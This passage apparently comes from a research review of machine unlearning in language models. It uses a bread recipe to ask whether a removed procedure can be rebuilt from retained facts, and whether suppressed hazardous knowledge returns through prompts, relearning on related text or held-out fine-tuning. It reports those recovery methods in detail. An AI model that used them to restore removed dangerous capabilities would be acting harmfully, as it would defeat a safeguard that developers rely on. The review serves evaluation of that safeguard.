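Knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science is more like component facts, and the unlearning methods did nothing to protect it. The less entangled models also kept more of this knowledge under two of the methods, but the results for RMU were unclear. A bread recipe and the facts about yeast probably share more structure than biology and chemistry do, so they are likely to be harder to separate.

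### When facts and steps share a text

A chapter on sourdough might explain how yeast ferments sugar and then give a recipe. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole chapter. Dropping it would barely harm the model's knowledge of fermentation, which books on brewing and biology also cover, but the model would lose useful facts that appear mainly in bread recipes. A novel in which a character bakes a loaf might also pass the filter with every step intact.

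SGTM also labels whole texts. If the chapter counts as hazardous, everything the model learns from it goes into the reserved weights, including the facts about yeast. The rest of the model then has to learn those facts from other texts. Absorption could make this harder. If the reserved weights start to handle yeast in general, the model may also use them to store some facts from unlabelled texts about beer, and the developer will delete those facts along with the recipe. This might explain part of SGTM's damage to the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry, but Shilov and colleagues did not test it. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible with any method when the unwanted ability overlaps heavily with useful ones.

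Even perfect labels might not keep a procedure out of a model, because the model might rebuild it from the facts it retains. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from the harmless data left after filtering.

None of these studies measured a procedure and its component facts separately. O'Brien and colleagues and Jin and colleagues tested hazardous knowledge with short questions, mostly multiple-choice. The experiments with SGTM and GRAM measured how well models predict text. That measure is an average, so one wrong step that ruins a recipe would hardly change it. Rathi and Radford came closest, because they also had their models write answers to common health questions. A language model graded those answers for relevance, coherence and correctness, but nobody checked whether a model that had lost a medical procedure still knew the facts behind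 it.

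## Rebuilding a procedure from retained facts

A model that has lost a bread recipe but kept everything it knows about yeast, flour and ovens might simply work the recipe out again. This is the main objection to removing procedures while sparing their component facts, and it applies even to a perfect unlearning method. It has three premises:

1. After unlearning, the model still has the component facts.
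2. It still has its general ability to reason.
3. The facts and the reasoning ability are together enough to produce the procedure.

If all three premises hold, removing the procedure alone has no lasting effect. A developer can't reject the premises about facts and reasoning, because the developer set out to keep both. (The objection applies only partly to current methods, because they often damage the component facts they were meant to preserve, as the results on DUSK showed.) The dispute is mostly about whether facts and reasoning are enough to rebuild the procedure.

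### Axioms, theorems and tigers

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, divide a model's knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which follow from them. In their example, the axioms are six features of animals. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a cat that is big and striped is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra. A developer who removes the concept of a tiger has to leave "big" and "striped" in place, because the model needs them for zebras. A user can then define a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again.

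Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning: using the prompt to give a model knowledge that it has lost or never had. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ the unlearned one and $\hat X$ a set of questions about the forbidden subject, then with a suitable prompt

$$M(\hat X) \approx \hat M(\text{prompt} + \hat X).$$

A model that never saw a tiger in training can still learn about tigers from a prompt, so even exact unlearning, the best any unlearning method can do, doesn't prevent this. Similarly, the *Deep Ignorance* models answered questions well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, although they expect filters to have limits too.

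For procedures, the tiger example is less worrying than it looks, because the user who defines a tiger supplies the combination of features that the developer removed. Someone who types a complete bread recipe into the prompt already has the recipe, though the model might still help to adapt or correct it. The more serious case is a user who describes only the goal, such as a light loaf with an open crumb, and leaves the model to find the steps.

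Barez and colleagues describe that case in general terms. They treat knowledge as localised information and capabilities as the product of many pieces of knowledge interacting, sometimes across different subjects, so a harmful capability can emerge from pieces that are each harmless. They also warn that removing one route to a result may lead the model to another, much as a model without sourdough might suggest soda bread. A developer can point to a single training example and, with effort, to a fact spread over many documents, but no particular document taught the model an ability that comes from combining several others. *Position* (2026) uses the term "derived capability" for competence that extends beyond the examples in the forget set. In this part of their paper, Barez and colleagues reason about what could happen and do not measure how often models rebuild a procedure.

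The objection can also be stated as a choice among three bad options. Suppose facts A and B together imply C, and a developer wants the model to lose only C. The developer could remove A or B, but other users need them. Removing the model's ability to draw inferences would also work, but it would make the model useless. The third option is to train the model so that inference fails for A and B but works everywhere else. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, and this exception is complicated, so the training would probably either be easy to get around or damage other abilities. Refusal training does teach a kind of exception, but the model learns only what to withhold and can still make the inference.

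### Whether the facts are enough

A recipe involves choices that its component facts may not settle. Choosing five steps in order from ten plausible ones gives $10 \times 9 \times 8 \times 7 \times 6 = 30{,}240$ possible sequences. General knowledge rules out nearly all of these, since nobody can shape a dough before mixing it. Quantities are harder to recover. The fact that cold slows yeast doesn't imply that a sourdough needs five or six hours at 24 °C. That figure comes from someone timing a dough, or from detailed measurements of fermentation that the model may not have. Models also sometimes fail to combine facts that they retain.

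A user can still recover a procedure with missing figures by having the model guess them, baking the loaf and reporting back, but recovery is slower and less reliable. How much protection the missing figures give depends on the consequences of a failed attempt and on whether the user can recognise the failure.

The closest thing to a direct test is *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), in which Zhao, Luo and colleagues tried to make models forget 20 well-known computer science algorithms, one at a time, and then rebuild each from their remaining knowledge. An algorithm is a procedure with ordered steps and conditions, and its components (loops, lists, comparisons) have many other uses.

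To make a model unlearn an algorithm, the researchers asked it questions about the algorithm and used a second model to judge the answers. Training rewarded answers that were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. According to the judge, the trained models revealed nothing on 90–96% of test questions. In the recovery phase, each model received a programming problem that a slow method couldn't solve within the time limit. It could run code, and after a failed submission a copy of the model gave feedback on the error. There were 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help: no hint, a general hint about the approach, or a step-by-step explanation in words. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded for Gemma-4-12B, the largest of the three models.

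| Algorithm | What it does | No hint (%) | General hint (%) | Step-by-step hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | Finds the run of numbers with the largest sum | 98.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Dijkstra | Finds the shortest route through a network | 88.3 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Euclid | Finds the greatest common divisor | 37.5 | 40.6 | 67.2 |
| Moore | Finds the majority item in a list | 0.0 | 3.1 | 87.5 |
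| Strassen | Multiplies matrices quickly | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| Hierholzer | Finds a route that uses every link once | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| Average of all 20 | | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Without hints, the three models never rebuilt nine of the 20 algorithms. Difficulty explains much of the pattern. Of the 12 algorithms that a programming site rates 2 or 3 for difficulty, 11 were recovered by at least one model. No model recovered any of the six rated 4 to 7. Moore's algorithm is an exception, since it takes only a few lines of code but depends on a trick that is hard to think of. The recombination argument therefore seems to hold for procedures that follow readily from their parts but not, for these models, for procedures that need an unusual idea.

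The step-by-step hints, a form of ununlearning, mostly worked. The models could still carry out a procedure that they could no longer come up with.

Zhao and colleagues treat their recovery rates as an approximate upper bound, because unlearning may have left traces of the algorithm in the weights. But the rates could also be too low. Training rewarded the models for not revealing an algorithm, which might have discouraged them from using it even when they could have derived it. The researchers tried to limit this by leaving programming problems out of the unlearning data. In a separate experiment, they skipped unlearning and only blocked words related to the algorithm's name while the model wrote. Recovery still dropped by 19–39%, so ordinary success on these problems seems to depend heavily on recognising a familiar method.

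Recombination is also easier in programming, where a model can check each attempt immediately against a test suite and work out the right answer by logic alone. In baking, a model can't taste the loaf or deduce a rising time that nobody has measured.

### Joining scattered facts

A model that can't work out a procedure within one answer may still learn it in training, because models can put facts together during training without writing anything down. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could infer censored knowledge from hints scattered over many documents. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on statements of the distance between "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. No document said that the city was Paris, but when the researchers later asked which city it was, what country it was in or what people ate there, the model often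 gave answers that fitted Paris. In other experiments, models trained on single coin flips could estimate a coin's bias, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function that connected them.

In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on each of the four tasks where the researchers compared them. But the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complex structures, and the models never learned some of the functions. The models also had a lot of evidence to learn from, with about 5,000 distance statements for each unknown city. Removing a recipe from the training data might leave thousands of remarks about dough and rising times, or only a handful. The paper therefore makes it plausible that a model could absorb parts of a procedure that no document sets out, but it doesn't show that this happens with real procedures.

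*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) is more sceptical that models can derive new knowledge from facts they met in training. Results from that year are a weak basis for confidence now, because newer models are much better at combining facts even without written reasoning, as the two-hop tests described earlier showed. Written reasoning helps further. In the experiment with algorithms, the version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length succeeded in 30.1% of attempts without hints, compared with 6.6% for the same-sized version that doesn't, although part of that gap probably existed before unlearning. All three models tested are far smaller than the leading ones. Next year's model may be able to rebuild a procedure that today's models can't, even if unlearning works equally well on both.

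The recombining can also take place across several models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse several models together even when each is safe on its own.

### Deep unlearning

If a model can deduce a removed fact from others, a stricter standard of unlearning has to take the others into account. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, supply one. Let $K$ be the set of facts that a model knows and $R$ a set of rules for deriving facts from other facts. The deductive closure $\Omega(K,R)$ is the smallest set that contains $K$ and everything the rules can derive from its own members. If unlearning removes the facts $U$, it has deeply unlearned a target fact $k$ when

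$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R).$$

In words, nobody can derive $k$ by applying the rules to what is left. Unlearning is superficial if it removes $k$ but still allows someone to derive it this way.

Their example uses an invented family. The target is "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". The model also knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. One rule connects them:

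$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y).$$

Substituting Camila for $X$, Wyatt for $Y$ and Xavier for $Z$ gives the target, though the rule ignores stepchildren. Removing only the target is therefore superficial. Deep unlearning must also remove either the fact about Camila's husband or the fact about Wyatt's father.

A deep unlearning set is minimal if putting back any one of its facts would make the target deducible again. With only these three facts and one rule, the two minimal sets are the target plus the marriage and the target plus the fatherhood. The set of all three facts is deep but not minimal. In a larger family, the same fact can be deduced in many more ways, through siblings, uncles and grandparents. Finding the best set is computationally hard in general. For more than half of the facts in their dataset, Wu and colleagues found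 between 6 and 17 minimal sets.

They score a method in two ways. With $\mathcal{M}$ for the collection of minimal sets and $U^*$ for the one that the method came closest to removing in full,

$$\text{Recall} = \max_{V \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{|U \cap V|}{|V|}, \qquad \text{Accuracy} = \frac{|(K \setminus U^*) \setminus U|}{|K \setminus U^*|}.$$

Recall measures the share of a minimal set that has been removed, and accuracy measures the share of all other facts that remain. In the three-fact family, removing only the target gives a recall of 1/2 and an accuracy of 1. Removing all three facts gives a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 0. Removing the target and the marriage fact gives 1 for both.

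That perfect score is a problem for anyone who wants to keep component facts. The marriage is a true fact with other uses, and the model has lost it. Accuracy doesn't measure this loss because it excludes the facts in $U^*$. In deep unlearning, removing a supporting fact is part of the task.

The conflict follows from the definition. Let $F$ be the component facts that a developer wants to protect, so that $U$ contains none of them. Then all of $F$ remains in $K \setminus U$, and anything the rules can derive from $F$ they can also derive from $K \setminus U$:

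$$\Omega(F, R) \subseteq \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R).$$

If the target follows from the protected facts, deep unlearning is impossible unless the developer removes one of those facts or changes the rules. This is the same dilemma as with A, B and C, where $R$ is now the model's ability to reason. If the target doesn't follow from the protected facts, there is no conflict, and the developer can look for something other than the protected facts to remove.

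### Forgetting one fact in a connected set

Wu and colleagues built a dataset of 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They trained four models on it, the largest being Llama 3 8B, and then used four unlearning methods to remove each of 55 relationships, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove the target relationship alone with little other damage. But at a recall of at least 0.8, the highest accuracy any method reached was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, so unlearning one fact meant losing nearly a quarter of the others.

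Removing one relationship is difficult partly because it can require removing more than ten facts. The damage also fell mostly on closely related knowledge. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for birth years, birthplaces and jobs but was only about 0.6 for other family relationships. Facts about yeast are related to a bread recipe in roughly the same way, so they are the facts most at risk when the recipe is removed.

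In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) removed single real-world facts and asked questions that depend on them. For example, if the fact of who runs Tesla is removed, the model should no longer be able to name the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive. The table gives the share of questions for which the correct answer was still the model's top prediction after NPO with extra training on facts to keep.

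| Model | Removed facts, before (%) | Removed facts, after (%) | Multi-hop questions, before (%) | Multi-hop questions, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2 | 66.8 | 98.1 | 90.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 89.1 | 36.6 | 81.4 | 88.5 |

The Llama result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the model could still produce two-thirds of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten. Phi forgot much more, yet did slightly better on the questions that depended on those facts. But a model can answer such a question correctly even when it gets an intermediate fact wrong. For example, the original model correctly answered "Europe" when asked which continent the home country of the sports team Castres Olympique is in, even though it named that country as the United Kingdom instead of France.

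Choi and colleagues' remedy, MUNCH, splits a question into smaller ones and has the original model answer each. If the unlearned model assigns any of these answers a very low probability, the system declines to answer the whole question. On Llama, this cut correct answers to forbidden multi-hop questions from 90.0% to 7.4%, and to permitted ones from 95.4% to 86.2%. MUNCH blocks only certain inferences and does so outside the weights, and it requires the provider to keep a copy of the original model. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't erase the knowledge. They hesitate to recommend erasing multi-hop knowledge through training, because all facts may be connected if one follows enough links, and nobody has settled how many links to remove.

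Strict rules miss much of what a reader could infer. Someone who attends a company's board meetings and signs its executive decisions is probably its chief executive, though neither fact proves it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) included such evidence in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. For each of 200 real facts per model, they collected related facts that the unlearned model still held with some confidence, following chains of up to three links. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated how strongly those facts supported the target fact, from 0 to 5. A model might seem to have forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano while retaining the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

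Measured effectiveness fell by at least 20% in 33 of 40 settings, and by more than 30% in 27, once the judge could use related facts. The settings covered two models and a range of unlearning methods. Some of the largest percentage drops came from methods that had barely worked, including one drop from 0.027 to 0.007 on a scale where 1 is complete success. In the more effective settings the drop was often moderate, such as from 0.690 to 0.585 for NPO on Llama 3 8B.

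The judge had an easier task than someone trying to recover a lost fact, because it was given the target in advance and only had to rate the evidence. In one example, it inferred that an architecture firm had created a Toronto building because the firm was known for its link to a property company that owned the building. Those two clues reasonably support a suspicion, but few people would arrive at the fact from them alone. This difference matters more for procedures, where it is much easier to recognise that a set of facts supports a recipe than to find the recipe.

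Wei and colleagues also write that methods that preserved nearby knowledge left the facts supporting the target largely intact, though their figures are more mixed. In one setting, gradient ascent on Llama left 95% of the model's answers about nearby facts unchanged but only 26% of the supporting facts in place. The target was still almost as easy to infer as before, so a few surviving facts can evidently be enough to infer it.

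The form of the question also matters. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that reach the same removed fact by six kinds of reasoning. The six include chains, which run from one fact to the next; elimination, which rules out alternatives until one is left; and backward reasoning, which starts from a false consequence and concludes that the premise is false. The scores below show the percentage by which Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell after unlearning, so a negative score means that the model improved.

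| Method | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | Backward reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

Attention shifting trains a model to pay less attention to the important words in forbidden text. NPO looks fairly successful on direct questions and chains, which earlier benchmarks mostly used, but much less so on the other two. None of the six methods tested combined thorough forgetting with good general reasoning and resistance to recovery. PALU produced the most forgetting on one dataset, with a score of 93.0%, but the model kept only half of its original reasoning performance.

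Qian and colleagues limit their conclusions to factual knowledge, and the same limit applies to the other studies of connected facts. Each chain of facts in these studies leads to one right answer, such as a name or a continent. The experiments didn't test choosing steps, ordering them or setting quantities, so the results can't show how often a model would rebuild a working recipe. They do show that removing one fact from a connected set rarely removes what the remaining facts imply.

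### Cutting the paths

One response is to find each way a model could infer the removed information and block it with as little change as possible. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, do this for facts from the Harry Potter books. A model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it knows that both are children of Arthur and Molly.

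Their method, DUMIC, starts by asking the model for facts connected to the target. It also looks for related names that appear in the model's activations but not in its answers, which on Gemma 4 31B raised the share of targets with at least one known route from 76% to 93%. A second model then discards routes that don't really support the target. Finally, DUMIC chooses which supporting facts to remove. If $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$, and $\mathcal{S}$ contains every set of facts that breaks all the routes, the choice is

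$$S^* = \arg\min_{S \in \mathcal{S}} \sum_{t \in S} u(t).$$

Choosing which facts to remove is a minimum cut problem, a standard problem in the mathematics of networks. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father and 0.7 that he is Ginny's, and 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.6 that she is Ginny's. Two routes connect Ron to Ginny, one through each parent. The cut with the lowest total confidence, $0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3$, removes the facts about Ginny's parents and keeps those about Ron's.

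Wang and colleagues compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets plus every supporting fact found, and the targets plus only the facts in the cut. The table shows results for NPO with a retention loss. "Routes broken" measures, from 0 to 1, how far the supporting routes have weakened. "Nearby facts" is the share of other facts close to the target for which the model's answer stayed the same.

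| Model and forget set | Routes broken | Nearby facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets alone | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 |
| Gemma 4 31B, targets alone | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Gemma 4 31B, all supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Gemma 4 31B, minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 |

The cut causes somewhat less forgetting but avoids most of the damage to nearby facts. It worked less well with more targets. On Qwen, the average score for broken routes fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, possibly because the search missed more of the routes for the additional targets.

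A high score in the first column is a bad result for a developer who wants to preserve component facts. A route breaks when the model gets one of its supporting facts wrong or loses confidence in it, so a high score means that the model has lost supporting facts. The second column doesn't measure this loss, because Wang and colleagues excluded supporting facts from it. Even removing the targets alone broke more than half of the routes on Qwen, though some of those routes may have run through other targets.

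A minimum cut can use weights other than the model's confidence. If every component fact had to be kept, a route made entirely of component facts could not be cut, and the developer would again have to limit the model's reasoning or its answers. A route that passes through a detail with almost no other use, such as the rising time of one particular dough, could be broken with little other loss. Experiments on the Weasley family can't show whether real procedures have such bottlenecks, or whether a capable model could estimate the missing figure.

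## Removed or suppressed: recovery through further training

A model that writes a sourdough recipe after unlearning may have derived it from the facts it kept, or the recipe may still have been in its weights because unlearning only suppressed it. To find out whether knowledge survived, researchers train the unlearned model a little further and measure how much returns. They disagree about how to interpret the results, partly because they mean different things by unlearning.

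### Three outcomes with one name

Researchers use "unlearning" for untraining, for removing a whole behaviour, and for suppression, which keeps knowledge out of the model's answers but leaves it in the weights. Triantafillou and colleagues, who distinguish the first two, propose keeping the word for removing a behaviour, whereas *Position* reserves "machine unlearning" for undoing the influence of particular data and would describe most other work as suppression, editing or alignment.

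To see how far untraining can be from removing a behaviour, consider a measure that Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work. The memorization score of a training example $x_i$ with correct answer $y_i$ is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big],$$

the chance that a model gets the example right after training on all the data, minus the chance after training on everything else. A bread recipe that resembles thousands of others scores close to zero. If the forget set contains only a few recipes like that, perfect untraining leaves the model almost unchanged, while removing the ability to write bread recipes requires a large change. The usual privacy test, which tries to detect whether particular texts were in the training data, could therefore give a good result for a model that still bakes perfectly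 well.

Removing data also doesn't guarantee that the model's outputs change. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* cites CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the data include people's own photographs of him. The paper argues that removal works on separate pieces of training data and can't target a pattern learned across many of them, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule. Triantafillou and colleagues accept a similar limit, since their definition requires an identifiable set of training examples for the behaviour and they leave out general capabilities without one. Sourdough falls in between, because a developer could list the bread recipes but not every text that taught the model something about baking.

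*Position* illustrates what a narrow test can miss. Suppose a company trains a model on mathematical reasoning copied without permission from another company's model, and later has to make the model unlearn it. If the model then refuses every question in the copied data, a test using only those questions will show complete forgetting, even if the model is still better at mathematics in general because of that data. *Position* recommends testing this derived capability on new problems, and checking whether further training restores it more easily than in a model retrained without the data.

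### Jogging the model's memory

Testing a model with prompts shows only how it responds to those prompts, and someone may later find one that recovers more. Further training changes the weights directly. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that further training tends to recover at least as much knowledge as adversarial prompts or attempts to read it from activations. It is also a realistic threat, because anyone can train a model whose weights are public, and some companies let customers train their models online.

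In an early study, *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) kept the answers out of the new training text because the model might otherwise just relearn them. In one experiment, they made a model forget text about Harry Potter, then trained it on part of that text with no sentences naming Hermione Granger. The model began to give her name again.

For WMDP, Hu and colleagues further trained the unlearned models on paragraphs of general public knowledge loosely related to a few of the questions. They then asked 70 questions without the multiple-choice options, and a language model scored the answers from 1 to 10. The average score was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after the further training, close to the level before unlearning. RMU was partly more resistant. They could easily recover its multiple-choice answers but couldn't restore the model's ability to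 complete sentences.

A toy experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests why unrelated-looking text can have this effect. They trained a model on lists of first names that included "Anthony Mark", made it forget the lists, and then trained it on passages that stopped at "Anthony". The model became more likely to continue with "Mark", a name the new passages never contained. It eventually produced the pair in every test if the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, but never did if the pair had appeared only once.

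The steps of a recipe are closely linked in this way, so training on one step might bring back the rest. Training on component facts could have the same effect. A developer who protects a model's knowledge of yeast keeps the facts most closely tied to the recipe, and a brewer who later trains the model on brewing texts might revive a suppressed recipe by accident. Hu and colleagues didn't test procedures, so how often this would happen is unknown.

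### Testing with facts held back

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) turned this idea into a more rigorous test. They made a model unlearn a set of independent facts, such as the years of unrelated historical events, then trained it on some of them ($T$) and tested it on the rest ($V$). The year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so training on $T$ can't teach the answers in $V$. If the model gets those right again, they must still have been in the weights.

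Their definition of removal is strict. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete when

$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the weights would have been no different, apart from chance, if the true answer had been the other one. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger measured

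$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. That overstates the surviving knowledge a little, because guessing on four-option questions gives a score of 25%. If the original model scored 60%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, or about 79% of the original margin over guessing. Even with that correction, most of the knowledge was still there. RMU did little better when they made it strong enough to ruin the model's performance on the retain set.

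The result was different for random birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model themselves. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, so those models answered at most 35% of the held-out questions correctly. A model that had never seen the birthdays answered 31.2% correctly after the same kind of training. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added late in training are more superficial and easier to remove, although they tried only one such dataset. Benchmarks that teach a model invented facts just before unlearning them may therefore make unlearning methods look more effective than they are.

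A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger tested a milder case. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, which left the information in place. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and further training brought it back to 83%.

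Procedures are a much harder case because their parts aren't independent. Deeb and Roger used a filtered version of WMDP partly because the original contains questions that test skills, and they say their test doesn't cover capabilities such as coding. For example, a model that learns to shape a sourdough loaf after the first rise can infer that the second rise follows the shaping. A model that learns to rescue one dense loaf has learned something about rescuing others. Its score on held-out questions would improve even if it had never known how to make bread. Splitting the questions by recipe doesn't solve this, since practice with baguettes also helps with sourdough.

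The test might work for nearly arbitrary details, such as the rising time of a particular dough, though anyone who has read a few recipes can guess a plausible range. It can't cleanly measure the choice and order of steps or the correction of errors, which make up most of the difference between know-how and a list of facts. To measure those, a tester would have to drop the independence requirement and compare the unlearned model with a reference model given the same further training, as *Position* recommends. Any improvement in the reference model would be new learning, and faster improvement in the unlearned model would suggest that some know-how had survived.

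### When the test teaches the answer

Feng and colleagues argue that leakage affects tests of simple facts too. They took Phi-1.5, which predates the invented author biographies in TOFU and so had never seen them, and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of the authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, apparently because patterns in how the questions were written helped it choose the right answers. The set has ten questions for each author, so unless the split kept authors apart, some of the improvement could also come from facts shared between the training and held-out questions. The same improvement in an unlearned model would look like recovered knowledge.

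They also found that recovery usually took less data when the new training text had the same format as the text used for unlearning, such as multiple-choice questions in both cases. A tester who doesn't know which format the developer used may therefore recover little and wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

Feng and colleagues raise a similar objection to algorithmically optimised prompts for extracting forgotten answers, which may supply the answers themselves. By their estimate, one published prompt could hold about 1,500 bits of information, and encoding the WMDP answers it produced would take about 1,430. That capacity doesn't show that the prompt contained the answers. The algorithm had worked with fewer than ten of the questions, so the answers to the rest would have had to come from somewhere else. Feng and colleagues did produce a prompt that raised an ordinary model's score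 from 39.9% to 53.8%, but they had first trained the model used to create it on the test questions.

Their criticism is strongest where the training data and the test share a format or an author, and weaker where training on a little text restores much of the lost accuracy. In an earlier experiment that they describe, RMU lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 64.4% to 29.9%, and training on a handful of examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. So few examples could hardly have taught the model hundreds of biology answers. They could have restored its ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but that would raise accuracy only if the model still had the knowledge.

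### Reversible and irreversible damage

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) classify unlearning by whether it also ruins what the model should keep and whether further training reverses it. Ideally, unlearning is irreversible and affects only the target. They tested several methods on scientific abstracts and computer code, sometimes with many removal requests in sequence. The table gives results for Yi-6B, which scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set before unlearning. WAGLE is a technique that changes only the most influential weights.

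| Unlearning | Text used for relearning | Forget set, before and after relearning (%) | Retain set, before and after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, moderate | Forget set | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent, aggressive | Forget set | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 |
| Gradient difference with WAGLE | Retain set | 37.8 → 46.9 | 55.9 → 58.3 |
| Gradient difference with WAGLE, stronger | Unrelated text | 27.8 → 31.5 | 51.4 → 53.5 |

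After moderate gradient ascent, the model seemed broken, but it recovered fully with relearning. The scores alone are weak evidence that the knowledge had survived, because the relearning text was the forget set itself. Some models even scored higher than the original, which suggests that they had learned something new. Xu and colleagues found stronger evidence in the activations. They measured how far the average activation had moved from the original along the two most important directions in each layer. Before any relearning, the distance was about 12 after moderate gradient ascent and 133 after the aggressive version. The first model's internal structure was still largely intact, even though its answers were useless.

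Xu and colleagues are generous in describing the WAGLE results as seemingly irreversible and not catastrophic. In the stronger case, the model lost about a fifth of its accuracy on the retain set. They also didn't retrain the model on the forget set, although a small part of that set had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments. Someone with a few examples of the forgotten material might therefore still recover it.

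They also tried to remove mathematical reasoning, which is closer to know-how, but had no well-defined retain set for it. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a model can lose a way of solving problems while keeping the mathematics behind it.

### Forgetting that nearly lasts

The strongest claim of durable forgetting comes from Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*. Their method, JensUn, trains a model to answer questions about the target with "No idea" and otherwise to match its original predictions. It measures both goals with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

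$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a more common measure of how much two distributions differ. Unlike KL divergence, JSD has an upper limit, and it also starts more gently. If the model currently gives the desired word a probability of $q$, the strength of the push towards that word is

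$$2(1-q) \ \text{ for KL}, \qquad q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q} \ \text{ for JSD}.$$

When $q$ is 0.01, these come to 1.98 and about 0.05. KL divergence changes the model drastically at the start, before the retention loss has any effect. With JSD the two losses grow together, so Singh and colleagues could continue unlearning for longer without ruining the model.

The test used 100 little-known facts about five historical topics, including the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. A fact counted as remembered if the model correctly answered any of several versions of a question about it. The original model remembered 76% of the facts. The table shows the percentage remembered after unlearning and after two kinds of further training.

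| Method | After unlearning | After training on unrelated text | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| KL divergence | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| JensUn, shorter unlearning | 0 | 3 | 23 |

They also ran a test much like Deeb and Roger's, training the model on the forgotten facts about two topics and testing it on the other three. It recalled 5% of the facts about those three, and 15% after more training. Such low recovery is impressive for a method that only teaches a model to say "No idea", which looks like suppression. The method's long training either overwrote most of the facts or hid them in a way that these tests don't uncover. The targets were separate facts with short answers, and the models had at most 8 billion weights.

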